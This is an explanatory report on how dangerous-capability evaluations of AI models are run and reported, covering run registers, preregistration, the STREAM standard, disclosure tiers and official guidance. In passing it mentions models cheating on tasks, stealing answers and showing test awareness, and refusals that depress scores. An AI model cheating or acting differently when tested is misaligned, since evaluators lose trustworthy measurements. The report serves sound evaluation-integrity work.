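Whether dropping crashed attempts biases the measured success rate depends on what caused the crashes. Suppose M makes 100 attempts and would succeed in 30. If a power cut ends ten attempts at random, about three of them would have been successes, so dropping all ten leaves about 27 / 90, or 30%. But if ten of M's successful exploits crash the target machine before the program records the flag, dropping those attempts leaves 20 / 90, or 22%.

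Outages are not always random either, because M spends longest on hard tasks and a longer attempt gives the server more time to fail. Repeating the broken attempts under the same settings is therefore safer than dropping them, provided the evaluator repeats all of them.

Timeouts need a similar distinction. If the time limit is part of the test, an attempt that exceeds it counts as a failure to complete the task in that time. If a deadline cuts off the whole run, the completed tasks may be mostly quick, easy ones. Running the tasks in random order makes an unfinished run much more useful, because the attempted tasks are then a fair sample of the set.

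The most damaging case is a run that somebody stops after looking at the score. Suppose M's true average is 40%, full runs vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the two halves of a run vary independently. A developer checks the score halfway through each run, abandons the run if the score is above 40%, and starts again. The first run the developer completes will average about 4.5 points too low on its first half, so its full score will average 37.7%. Even if the developer reports every completed run, the reported scores will be about 2.3 points too low on average.

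Stopping early is legitimate if the evaluator follows a rule fixed in advance and keeps the data. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) introduces optstop, a tool that stops sampling when an estimate is precise enough or when its interval has stopped changing. In tests on public benchmarks, it cut the planned attempts by 57% to 97% without affecting the score estimates. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* explains the statistics behind the tool. Optstop records the reason for every stop, so a reader can check that each one followed the rule.

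Any such rule is least reliable when successes are rare. A model that succeeds in 2% of its attempts has a 55% chance of failing 30 times in a row, and by then a score of zero can look stable. Optstop calls for more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities may need to be more cautious, since one genuine success can change the conclusion.

### A register of all runs

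An evaluator could record all this in a register with one line per run, in the same way that survey researchers give every case an outcome code. The evaluator should open the line before the run starts, because a label such as "debugging" is worth little if somebody chose it after seeing the score. Here is a register for M:

| Run | Label at the start | Attempts finished / planned | Successes | Why it ended | Had anyone seen the scores? | Reported? |
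|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debugging | 4 / 10 | 0 | The command shell did not load | Yes | No |
| 2 | Final test | 210 / 400 | 71 | Project lead stopped it: "wrong settings" | Yes | No |
| 3 | Final test | 130 / 400 | 31 | Provider outage | No | No |
| 4 | Final test | 400 / 400 | 92 | Completed | – | Yes |

Omitting run 1 is harmless. Run 3 had reached 24% when the provider failed, and adding its attempts to run 4's gives 123 / 530, which is still the reported 23%. Run 2 needs more explanation, because it had reached 34% when the project lead stopped it and the stated reason is vague. Leaving it out was right if its settings gave M the answers, but if they gave M a better scaffold, run 2 is the more informative test for a claim about what an attacker could do.

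The register should therefore also record the exact model version, prompts, scaffold, budget, task set and grader for each run. It should give the run's dates, name whoever started and stopped it, and link any repeat to the run it replaced. None of this reveals how to attack anything, so the evaluator could publish the register even when the transcripts must stay private.

An evaluator can still leave a line out of the table, but usage records offer a partial check. M's 400 attempts, at no more than 2.5 million tokens each, can use at most a billion tokens. If the provider billed the evaluator for three billion and the register accounts for only one billion, some runs are missing from the register. The check is weaker when a developer tests its own model, because the developer controls both records.

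### Preregistration and PREP-Eval

A register shows what an evaluator did, but not what they intended to do. Researchers in medicine and psychology record their intentions by preregistering their studies, which means depositing their methods and planned analysis in a time-stamped repository before collecting data. They may still deviate from the plan, but readers can see where they did.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that experiments on AI agents need preregistration more than experiments on people do, because running another version takes seconds and costs pennies. As a demonstration, Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull a later estimate towards it, in 2,430 versions of one experiment that varied the model, the prompt, the treatment of outliers and other choices. Some versions showed strong anchoring,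 some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented their results as a robust finding.

Vaccaro's template addresses several ways that runs go unreported. Researchers must state the token, time and retry limits in advance, along with the rules for excluding refused or malformed responses. They must also disclose how many prompts they tried and which models they tested during development. The template is for behavioural experiments, and Vaccaro thinks standard benchmarks leave less room for such choices. Dangerous capability evaluations that use custom scaffolds and repeatedly revised prompts are closer to behavioural experiments than to standard benchmarks.

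Carro and colleagues' PREP-Eval protocol has six phases:

1. Set the goals, and say what would count as success.
2. Choose the tests and the analysis, with reasons.
3. Write a project plan and preregister it.
4. Run pilots, then collect the full data.
5. Carry out the planned analysis and check unusual results.
6. Draw conclusions, then complete the registration with a final report that explains every deviation.

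Evaluators can keep the registration private or share it only with a trusted third party, which suits tests whose tasks are dangerous. They may return to an earlier phase, and they can keep each version of the plan so readers can follow the changes.

An evaluator could cheat by running the test first and registering the plan afterwards. Carro and colleagues suggest that outside feedback discourages this, because even a small change demanded by a reviewer would make the secret results useless. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) instead preregisters tests on models that have not yet been released. The study explored 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models, preregistered the protocol, and then tested later releases. It used the first eligible release, Grok 4.20, as the confirmatory test and five later models to check whether the result lasted.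 Outside evaluators cannot secretly run the protocol on a model before it is released, but its developer can.

At least one government institute, UK AISI, has preregistered its tests. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes writing, reviewing and approving both the experiments and a draft report before the institute gets access to a model. The plan covers the tasks, baselines, scoring, analysis and the kind of headline claims to expect. The institute does this mainly because a model's release may be imminent when testing starts, and quality checks are easier to do beforehand.

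This answers Carro and colleagues' concern that PREP-Eval is poorly suited to evaluations on very short timelines, because most of the planning can happen before the evaluation period begins. But UK AISI describes having plans reviewed by its research directors and external advisers, not depositing them publicly, so outsiders can't compare the plan with the result. *Evaluation Cards*, a 2026 reporting framework, checks for a publicly verifiable, time-stamped plan that predates the evaluation.

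### Can anyone plan elicitation in advance?

The more serious objection is that elicitation is exploratory. M's evaluator could not have known in advance that a reverse-engineering tool was broken or that compaction would help so much. A plan that fixed the prompt and scaffold on the first day would have kept the score at 15%, and a developer hoping for a low result might prefer such a plan for that reason.

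Carro and colleagues reply that preregistration doesn't forbid exploration and only shows which decisions came later. UK AISI preregisters its elicitation protocol but not the final prompts, setup or parameters, which staff choose after they get access. It also keeps elicitation tasks separate from the final test tasks.

For M, the evaluator would register the final tasks, the scoring rule, how to treat refusals and cheating, and the rule for when to stop elicitation. The evaluator could then try anything on the tuning tasks, as long as they recorded each run in the register. Once elicitation ended, the evaluator would deposit the chosen setup and run it on the final tasks. If the setup had scored 33% on the tuning tasks partly by luck and its true average were 29%, the final score would average 29%, assuming the two sets of tasks were equally hard.

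The reply works for selection among runs, but it doesn't solve weak elicitation. An evaluator can preregister a poor effort and carry it out faithfully. Readers therefore have to judge the stopping rule for elicitation on its merits, even when it has a time stamp.

If M refuses most of the tasks in the final run, as UK AISI's model B4 did, the evaluator should fix the problem, run the test again and report both scores. If M completes a dangerous attack in a debugging run that nobody planned or registered, the success still counts.

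## The STREAM standard and what published model reports disclose

Most outsiders see only the model report that a developer publishes with a new model, not the evaluator's register of runs or its transcripts. In mid-2025 there was no widely used standard for what a model report should include about dangerous capability evaluations. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports".

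The eight authors include staff from METR, the research group GovAI, Stanford University and SecureBio, which builds biology tests for AI models. Three of them separately extended a checklist that co-author Luca Righetti wrote in 2024. They then merged their drafts and revised the result using comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

The first version covers only benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues began there because such benchmarks are common in model reports, security and police agencies have studied these weapons closely, and there seems to be more agreement than in many other fields about what level of capability would be dangerous.

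STREAM scores measure the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation or the model. A report on a badly designed test can receive a full score if it gives readers enough information to see that the test is bad. The information has to be in the model report itself, so citing the paper that introduced a benchmark receives no credit.

### Minimum and full levels

The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. Each criterion has a minimum level, worth half a point, and a full level, worth one point.

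| Group | Minimum level | Full level adds |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | The capability measured and the kind of attacker; whether a score could be strong evidence either way; one sample question and answer | Why the test suits the threat; which scores would rule the capability in or out, and whether evaluators set them beforehand; whether the sample is typical |
| Test construction and grading (9) | Number of questions; answer format; who wrote the answer key; who or what graded the answers | How evaluators chose a subset of questions; changes to the designer's method; quality checks; how graders settled disagreements; an agreement statistic |
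| Elicitation (3) | Model versions; active safeguards; a list of elicitation methods | How the tested version differs from the released one; effort spent on getting round safeguards; detailed settings and limits |
| Model performance (3) | A suitable summary score; its uncertainty; results under other conditions, or a statement that there were none | Why that score is the right one; the number of runs behind it; figures for each condition, or the reason for testing only one |
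| Baseline (5) | Human participants' number, qualifications, scores, time and resources; or the reason for having none, and another point of comparison | Recruitment, incentives and uncertainty; or evidence for the reason given |
| Interpretation (5) | Conclusion about risk; what evidence would have changed it; expected improvement in the next few months; time staff had to consider the results; any disagreements | The weight of each piece of evidence; whether the developer preregistered its interpretation; how it handled disagreements |

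A report earns the half point only if it includes every item of the minimum. One that gives its token limit and temperature but doesn't say whether the model had tools gets zero for its elicitation methods. Three criteria apply only to human graders and three only to AI graders. Another three apply only to evaluations with human baselines, and two only to those without, so at most 23 criteria apply to an evaluation with one kind of grader. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully meets every criterion that applies.

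The elicitation criteria cover much of what went wrong on CORE-Bench and the UK cyber ranges. The minimum disclosure includes how evaluators prompted the model, how they sampled its answers, and which tools and scaffold it had. The full level adds the sampling settings, the token or time limits, how evaluators designed the prompts, and the data used for any further training. Evaluators must also describe how hard they tried to bypass the model's safeguards. STREAM's sample text reports 240 hours of work on this.

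To meet STREAM's minimum for human graders, a report must give their qualifications and affiliations, describe their instructions, and say whether they knew if a person or a model had written each answer. For full credit, it must also say how many graders there were, how evaluators recruited them, and how many marked each answer. For AI graders, a report must name the model and say whether anyone checked its grades against those of people or another AI. The name is useful because AI graders tend to favour answers from their own family of models. A developer that made no such check can still get full credit by explaining why.

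A report meets the minimum level for grader agreement if it says that its human graders agreed closely, while the full level requires a statistic. For human baselines, the full level includes reporting participants' incentives and how long they actually spent on the task. Poorly motivated participants score low, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

Evaluators may black out hazardous parts of the sample question and answer. STREAM's example hides the pathogen, the gene and every step of the procedure, but a reader can still see that the question asks for a long laboratory protocol and is about average in difficulty for the test.

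STREAM's sample texts are meant as examples of good reporting, but they still leave questions open. In one, a model averages 47.3% with the standard setup, 52.6% with extra scaffolding, and 63.7% when it also gets a larger budget and evaluators count the best of five answers. The last step changes both the budget and the scoring, so a reader can't tell how much of the 11-point gain an attacker would get from the larger budget alone.

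### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts independently graded most of the evaluations, but only one made the first assessment of the Gemini report. All three authors then discussed every judgment, settled a few by majority vote, and invited the companies to object.

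| Model report | Criteria at least partly met | What it did well | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 on one test of laboratory protocols; 8 of 22 on long-form questions about biological risk | Explained clearly why it had made the protocol test open-ended; gave human scores on a virology test | Confidence intervals on the virology test |
| Claude 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any test | Published a threshold for each benchmark; gave human scores on the virology test | Confidence intervals on the virology test; any sample from a private test of 33 questions on bioweapons |
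| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any test | Gave labelled confidence intervals on the virology test | Human scores |

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more of the three reports, and eight of those were fully met. A developer could therefore have improved its report a lot by copying what its competitors already did. No report met the other seven criteria, which include a sample question, a sufficiently complete account of elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion about risk. These three omissions might have been oversights, but Reed and colleagues also suggest that developers may have withheld elicitation details because these could help attackers or have commercial value.

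The virology test shows how one of these details can change a result. It asks models to find the problem in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a version with a single correct choice and reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1, which suggests no progress. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must select every correct choice. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier version had probably reached its ceiling. OpenAI did disclose the format it used, but SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out, so a reader in April 2025 could not have known that the format mattered.

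Reed and colleagues also added human experts' scores to the Gemini results. The model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Google DeepMind's own chart compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so it showed progress but not how close the model was to expert level. Reed and colleagues note that their comparison makes the model look better than it should on the virology test, because the human scores come from the harder version and the model's from the easier one.

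All three authors had also worked on STREAM, and they still found that applying it took some subjective judgment. The reports predate the standard, so the companies hadn't failed to follow it. Reed and colleagues chose reports that were more detailed than most, so the typical report that spring was probably worse.

### An RNA design test from September 2026

In early 2025, comparing models with human experts was useful because a model that scored lower could plausibly count as safe. This comparison mostly no longer works. GPT-5.5 exceeded all the expert scores on SecureBio's question-and-answer tests in April 2026, and SecureBio has since reported the same of frontier models generally. Developers now need harder tests to argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

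Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, contains such an argument. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. It concluded that the model does not reach a higher threshold, CB-2, which would require the ability to replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon.

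In one of the automated tests behind this conclusion, the model analyses and designs RNA sequences. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, quotes the test's conditions and criticises the wider case. It covers too few of STREAM's criteria to give a total score, but it does cover several that the 2025 reports handled badly.

| STREAM item | Disclosure for the RNA test | Where this leaves a reader |
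|---|---|---|
| Threat | The test is evidence about CB-2 | Can connect the test to a decision |
| Limits on the model | Two hours of tool calls, a GPU and one million tokens | Has details that belong to STREAM's full level |
| Limits on human participants | At most two to three hours | Can compare the two sets of conditions |
| Results under other conditions | The reviewers ask for scores at larger budgets, or a justification of this one | Can't tell whether the score was still rising |
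| Conclusion | Below CB-2, with reduced confidence | Knows that Anthropic sees the case as weaker than before |
| Outside confirmation of details kept private | None disclosed for chemical and biological risks | Has to trust Anthropic |

The reviewers could make their main criticism of the test because the limits were disclosed. They priced a million tokens at $50 and a researcher's time at about $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. Wages alone would give a ratio of 6 to 15, so the estimate depends on what one counts. The comparison with an attacker matters more, because CB-2 is about a well-resourced team, which could spend far more than $50 on tokens. If the score was still rising at a million tokens, the test is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability.

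The reviewers nevertheless agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have reached CB-2. Anthropic based most of its case on human experts, who judged that the model lacked strategic judgment and did not provide expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical advice. There may have been fewer than ten of these experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. STREAM's first version does not cover expert exercises of this kind, which were the most important evidence in this decision, except to require that a report state how much they contributed to its conclusion.

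Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also put that model below CB-2, partly on the grounds that it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. This reasoning is reasonable for two models so similar. But McCaslin and colleagues warn that repeated comparisons with the previous model can hide a steady rise in capability, since each model is only a little more capable than the one before. Any under-elicitation in the tests of Mythos 5.1 would also weaken the conclusion about Opus 5.5.

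Developers have also begun to record changes to their reports. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra includes a dated list of changes, with an entry from September 22, 2026, for updated alignment evaluations. STREAM has no criterion for recording changes, though readers who return to a report need to know which version of a test produced a score.

### What a fully compliant report can still hide

STREAM covers the evaluation that the developer chose to report. Its gaps are easiest to see when it is compared with the list of errors from survey research.

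| Source of error | What the full level shows | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that don't match the threat | Threat model, known limitations, one sample and a statement of whether it is typical | The other questions, which readers would need to check that statement; whether the model saw the answers in training |
| Scaffold, prompts and effort | Methods and limits behind the reported score | Setups that evaluators tried and dropped; why they stopped |
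| Graders | Who or what graded, how, and an agreement statistic | Whether one grader is stricter; which answers they disputed |
| Refusals | How far refusals affected the test, if the developer considers this relevant | Refusals that nobody looked for |
| Cheating and test awareness | Nothing specific | Both |
| Sampling error | An interval and the number of runs behind it | Results on each question; which sources of error the interval includes |
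| Unreported and aborted runs | Results under major alternative conditions | Repeats under the same conditions; runs that somebody stopped |

In the invented example of model M, the evaluator reported run 4 of its register and left out run 2, which had reached 34% when the project lead stopped it. STREAM requires the number of runs included in the reported statistics, so the evaluator could truthfully write "one" and earn full credit. The criterion on alternative conditions might reveal run 2 if its settings were very different, but not if it repeated the same test.

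Preregistering the threshold doesn't close this gap. STREAM asks whether evaluators decided beforehand which scores would rule out a capability, but M's developer could register a threshold of 40% with a government institute, run the test ten times and publish the lowest score. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies have sometimes tested several variants of a model to do well on a particular benchmark, and say that similar problems could arise in safety testing.

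A compliant report can also omit failed setups. M's elicitation log had five setups, one of which took 30 staff hours and didn't help. The report would describe the methods behind the final score in detail, but needn't mention the setup that failed or the reason for stopping after five.

The lack of item-level results matters most for graders. Cohen's kappa, one of the statistics that STREAM suggests, measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

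κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two graders who agree on 94 of M's 100 attack plans might pass the same 47 and fail the same 47. If the first grader passes all six disputed plans and the second passes none, chance agreement is 0.53 × 0.47 + 0.47 × 0.53 = 0.498, and κ = 0.88. If each grader passes three of the six, chance agreement is 0.5, and κ is again 0.88, although the choice of grader changes M's score by six points in the first case and not at all in the second. Spearman's correlation, which STREAM also suggests, is even less sensitive to differences in leniency because it compares only the ranking of the answers. A grader who gives every answer ten points too many would correlate perfectly with one who marks correctly.

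STREAM's reporting template also asks for a sample of a high-scoring response, which helps readers judge how alarming the model's best work is. A reader who suspects that a low score reflects a broken tool or a refusal would learn more from a sample of a failed response.

STREAM omits cheating and test awareness partly because it began with benchmarks, many of which are sets of questions that give a model few opportunities to cheat. McCaslin and colleagues think the standard would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. Most of the criteria would carry over, but METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that a cyber version would also need to require reporting each score under every treatment of cheating attempts.

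Better reporting cannot remove the gap between a test and the real threat. NTI (2026), a nonprofit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, describes a working group on interpreting biological evaluations. It distinguishes tests of a model, a whole system, safeguards, and how much AI improves people's performance, and notes that none directly measures biological risk.

### Audit Cards and Evaluation Cards

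Other proposals fill some of these gaps. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the circumstances of an evaluation. Its template covers who the evaluators are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Evaluators using it should also state their justifications, assumptions and limitations throughout.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on each part, using a scale of 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for what evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero on selection and payment. STREAM covers little of this, though it does require the developer to disclose its role in any benchmark it created with others.

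Some recent reports disclose more. In its summary for the Mythos 5.1 report, METR (2026) states that it worked on AI research capabilities under an unpaid agreement, had ten business days of access with visible reasoning, and received scores on 212 benchmarks from Anthropic. It adds that Anthropic could review and edit METR's text. For Mythos 5.2, METR's summary was published on November 9 but gives September 23 as the date of its observations, so readers can see that the findings describe an earlier snapshot of the model.

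*Evaluation Cards*, the framework published in June 2026, instead uses software to collect results and settings from existing databases, so evaluators don't have to fill in another form. The collection covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks of all kinds. At least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so it couldn't be checked against another party's. Some of the missing settings may be in documents that the databases don't cover, which readers would have to find themselves.

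Software can collect only what someone has published, so the project leaves pilot runs and changes made during a run to preregistration systems. For example, the software can detect that a temperature setting is missing, but it can't detect that nine runs went unreported.

For agents, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes a shorter list that includes retries, repeated trials, costs and how often people intervened. It also proposes that evaluators separately count the attempts that technically completed a task, those that did so within the rules, and those that someone verified independently. On METR's tasks, a stolen answer would fall into the first count but not the second, and readers could choose which count to use.

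### Would full disclosure help attackers?

Publishing more detail carries risks. A detailed account of a biological test may show attackers which steps are hard and how to get a model to help with them. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models. STREAM allows for both risks. A developer loses no credit for withholding sensitive details if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party publishes a statement about them in the model report.

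The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, had already proposed a way to decide who should see what. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from March 2025, has three tiers:

| Audience | Information |
|---|---|
| The public | Research question and field; general method; models tested; participants' backgrounds; sample tasks without hazardous details; method of analysis; main findings; limitations; full methods and results for public benchmarks |
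| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | Fully specified threat models; detailed methods; detailed interpretation of results; scaffolding, further training and other enhancements of the model |
| Those responsible for managing the risk, such as the developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities; private test sets; specific training data |

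The tiers are guidelines, and an item's tier can change depending on the results of an evaluation. For example, a vulnerability could be disclosed to a wider audience once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

The tiers and STREAM largely agree that sample questions should be published with the dangerous parts removed. Reed and colleagues add that publishing a single question is much less likely to spoil a test than publishing a whole set. The clearest conflict is over elicitation. STREAM's full level calls for prompts, settings and training data in the model report, while the Frontier Model Forum reserves most such details for trusted networks. Many of the experts it consulted wanted these details to be public, but there was no consensus. The Forum suggests that developers could at least publish the hours they spent and the general kinds of enhancement they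 used.

The Forum represents companies whose reports the public would be checking, so it has an interest in keeping details private. Its caution about enhancements is still partly justified, because a recipe for training a model to answer questions about pathogens would be useful to an attacker, although a token limit or the number of runs would not be.

Some experts told the Forum that developers should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The argument is sound because such a claim lets a developer apply weaker safeguards, and because a model that truly lacks the capability gives an attacker less to exploit. Anthropic's conclusion about CB-2 is such a claim, as is any report of M below 40%.

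Much of the information that STREAM does not cover could be published with little risk. This includes the number of runs started, why each one ended, outcome codes for every attempt, the score at each token budget, and each grader's verdicts by question number. However, a log of failed setups could save an attacker time, so the public version might give only the hours, score and general type of each setup. On a public benchmark, question numbers reveal which dangerous questions a model answered correctly, so the evaluator should replace them with random ones.

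With these records, the public could recalculate a score, see whether one grader or one run determined it, and judge how much effort went into elicitation. The public still couldn't tell whether the hidden questions resemble a real attack or whether a grader was right about a protocol. Checking this requires a reviewer with confidential access to records that the evaluator keeps but doesn't publish. If the reviewer states only that the testing was rigorous, readers have to trust a reviewer they don't know instead of the developer. They need to know which records the reviewer read, how long the work took, and whether the developer could change the statement's wording.

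## What official guidance and the EU Code of Practice ask evaluators to record

A reviewer with confidential access can read only the records the evaluator kept. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed guidance on what outside evaluators should record while they prepare, run and debug a test. The guidance is voluntary, but EU law requires developers of the most advanced models to document their evaluations and show the documents to a regulator on request.

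### What the Network's guidance covers

The guidance is for evaluators who run existing tests graded by a program or an AI model. It excludes tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, assessments by experts, studies of how much AI helps people with a task, and the interpretation of results. M's hacking exercises are out of scope because M uses tools over many steps, and UK AISI's cyber ranges are out of scope too. The Network notes that many of the practices also suit agent tests, but it refers readers to other documents for scaffold design. Its members plan further guidance focused particularly on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

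Under the guidance, evaluators should record each change to the prompt or settings during elicitation, the reason for it and its effect on the results. They should also list the settings they tried and discarded, and explain how they chose the final ones. M's five-line elicitation log would meet this standard. It also gives the staff hours spent on each setup, but evaluators can follow the guidance without recording those hours or why they stopped. An evaluator who gave up after two prompts can therefore comply as fully as one who tried 200, although readers of the log will see the difference.

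Under the guidance, evaluators should always use the same graders, rubrics and scoring criteria for every model they compare. They may vary the prompts and settings if the aim is to measure each model's best performance.

### Separate tasks for tuning and for the final score

The Network suggests dividing the tasks into three sets:

- an exploratory set of two to five tasks, which the evaluator tries by hand to see how the model behaves
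- a tuning set of 70–80% of the tasks, for comparing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set of 20–30%, for the reported score only

No task should be in more than one set, and evaluators should not look at the evaluation set while tuning. Otherwise they will keep changes that happen to suit those tasks, and the score of the setup they choose will be too high, like the best score from several runs. The Network calls failure to separate the data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

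The suggested shares work better for large tests than for small ones. With M's 40 exercises, they would leave only 8 to 12 for the reported score, and the standard error would rise from 6.2 points to between 11 and 14. A score of 23% would be weak evidence that M is below the developer's 40% line. With 400 similar exercises, 80 to 120 would remain, and the standard error would be about 4 points. Many dangerous capability tests are small because realistic tasks are expensive to write. Anthropic's private bioweapons test for Claude 4, for example, had 33 questions.

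The percentages are only a rule of thumb. According to a footnote in the guidance, the number of tasks in the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more than its share of the total. An evaluator with 40 exercises could tune on ten and keep 30 for the final test. That gives a standard error of about 7 points, but choosing between setups on the basis of ten exercises is less reliable. M's evaluator avoided the problem by tuning on other exercises.

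Another option is to tune on four fifths of the tasks, score the remaining fifth, and rotate until every task has been scored. This uses all 40 tasks but takes five rounds of elicitation. Each round may also produce a different setup, so the combined score measures the evaluator's elicitation method rather than a single setup.

An evaluator who keeps the final tasks out of sight also won't notice a tool that breaks only on those tasks. Under the guidance, evaluators should read transcripts, especially of failed or odd attempts, and document any fault they find. They should then decide whether to repeat the affected part and record what they did. Fixing a fault after seeing the final results is a form of tuning, so readers need the scores from before and after the fix.

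### Logs, tags and graders

The Network says that summary scores aren't enough and that evaluators should keep the full logs of the tested model and of any AI grader. They should also record the model version, the provider, the prompt templates, the sampling and scoring settings, and the identifier of the exact code version. Without these details, the logs may make no sense later. For example, if the token limit isn't recorded, a reader could mistake a transcript cut off at 2.5 million tokens for one in which the model gave up.

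Each log should have a tag showing whether it belongs to a debugging run, a development run or the final test, and how it relates to other runs. The Network recommends alternating between small debugging runs and larger ones before the full test, so even a careful evaluator will have many logs that don't count towards the score.

The guidance doesn't require evaluators to add the tag before they see the result, or to note why a run stopped. M's run 2 had reached 34% when the project lead stopped it, and somebody could label it "debugging" the next day. Preregistration, which the guidance calls best practice, would make that harder. The guidance also sets no minimum period for keeping logs and doesn't say who may ask to see them.

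Evaluators who use an AI grader should compare a representative sample of its verdicts with people's verdicts. They may also use several graders and calculate how well they agree. One technique the Network suggests, prediction-powered inference, uses the human sample to correct the AI grader's average:

corrected score = AI grader's average on all items + average of (human grade − AI grade) on the items both marked

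Suppose an AI grader passes 30% of 400 attack plans written by M. An expert marks 50 of them and passes 12, while the AI grader passed 15 of the same 50. The correction is (12 − 15) / 50, or −6 points, so the corrected score is 24%. If the two disagreed on five of the 50 plans, the standard error is about 5 points, compared with 6 for the expert's 50 marks alone. The uncorrected 30% has a smaller standard error, 2.3 points, but it estimates the share of plans the AI grader would pass, not the share the expert would pass.

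Anyone can make this correction with both sets of marks for the same 50 plans, but not with an agreement rate alone.

### NIST's drafts and Canada's advice on sharing

The Network's guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices that CAISI wrote for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft on January 30, 2026, and invited comments until March 31. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version by early December, and the Network's July guidance still cites the draft.

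The NIST draft is more useful than the Network's guidance for a test like M's because it covers agent systems as well as language models. The Network refers readers to the draft, among other documents, for advice on scaffolds and the isolated environments in which agents work.

NIST has since drafted advice on studies of how much AI improves people's performance, one type of test the Network excludes. It opened the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment on November 24, with a deadline of February 22. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.

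These documents mostly concern how to run a test. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), asks evaluators to disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings (including the temperature and system prompt), the limits on interpretation, and any conflicts of interest. If evaluators use an AI grader, they should give its model version and prompt, and say how extensively people checked its verdicts.

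ISED asks evaluators to give a confidence interval for almost every result. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%, so a model that answers 87 correctly may not be better. That interval accounts only for the choice of questions, not for the effects of graders and prompts that Messing measured.

Like the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, the Canadian advice distinguishes between three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and developers, who may need full details of a weakness to fix it. Evaluators should withhold dangerous questions and answers, methods of getting past safeguards, and a large part of any test set that could end up in training data. If part of the set is already public, the private part serves as a check, because a model that scores far higher on the public questions than on equally hard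 private ones has probably seen the public ones before.

ISED's default is to share as much as possible, but its list of what to share doesn't mention discarded settings or the number of runs. An evaluator could keep every record the Network recommends, disclose everything on ISED's list, and still leave the public unaware that the reported setup was the best of 20 it tried.

### What the EU Code asks of evaluations

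The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is for developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. These developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and large-scale manipulation. The drafters say in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations.

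Appendix 3 of the chapter requires evaluations to have three qualities:

- internal validity, which means that the results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting and free of flaws in method that could undermine them
- external validity, which means that the results are a suitable guide to the model's behavior outside the test
- reproducibility, which means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions

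The glossary suggests how a developer might demonstrate each one. For internal validity, it suggests steps including using large samples, disclosing the settings, repeating tests with different prompts, reading transcripts closely, and reporting statistics on how well human graders agree. For external validity, a developer might document how the test differs from the real situation. For reproducibility, the developer might give its data, code and elicitation methods to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules.

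Nearly all of these are process records, but the glossary lists them only as examples, so a developer could point to its large sample and careful reading of transcripts and leave out the agreement between graders.

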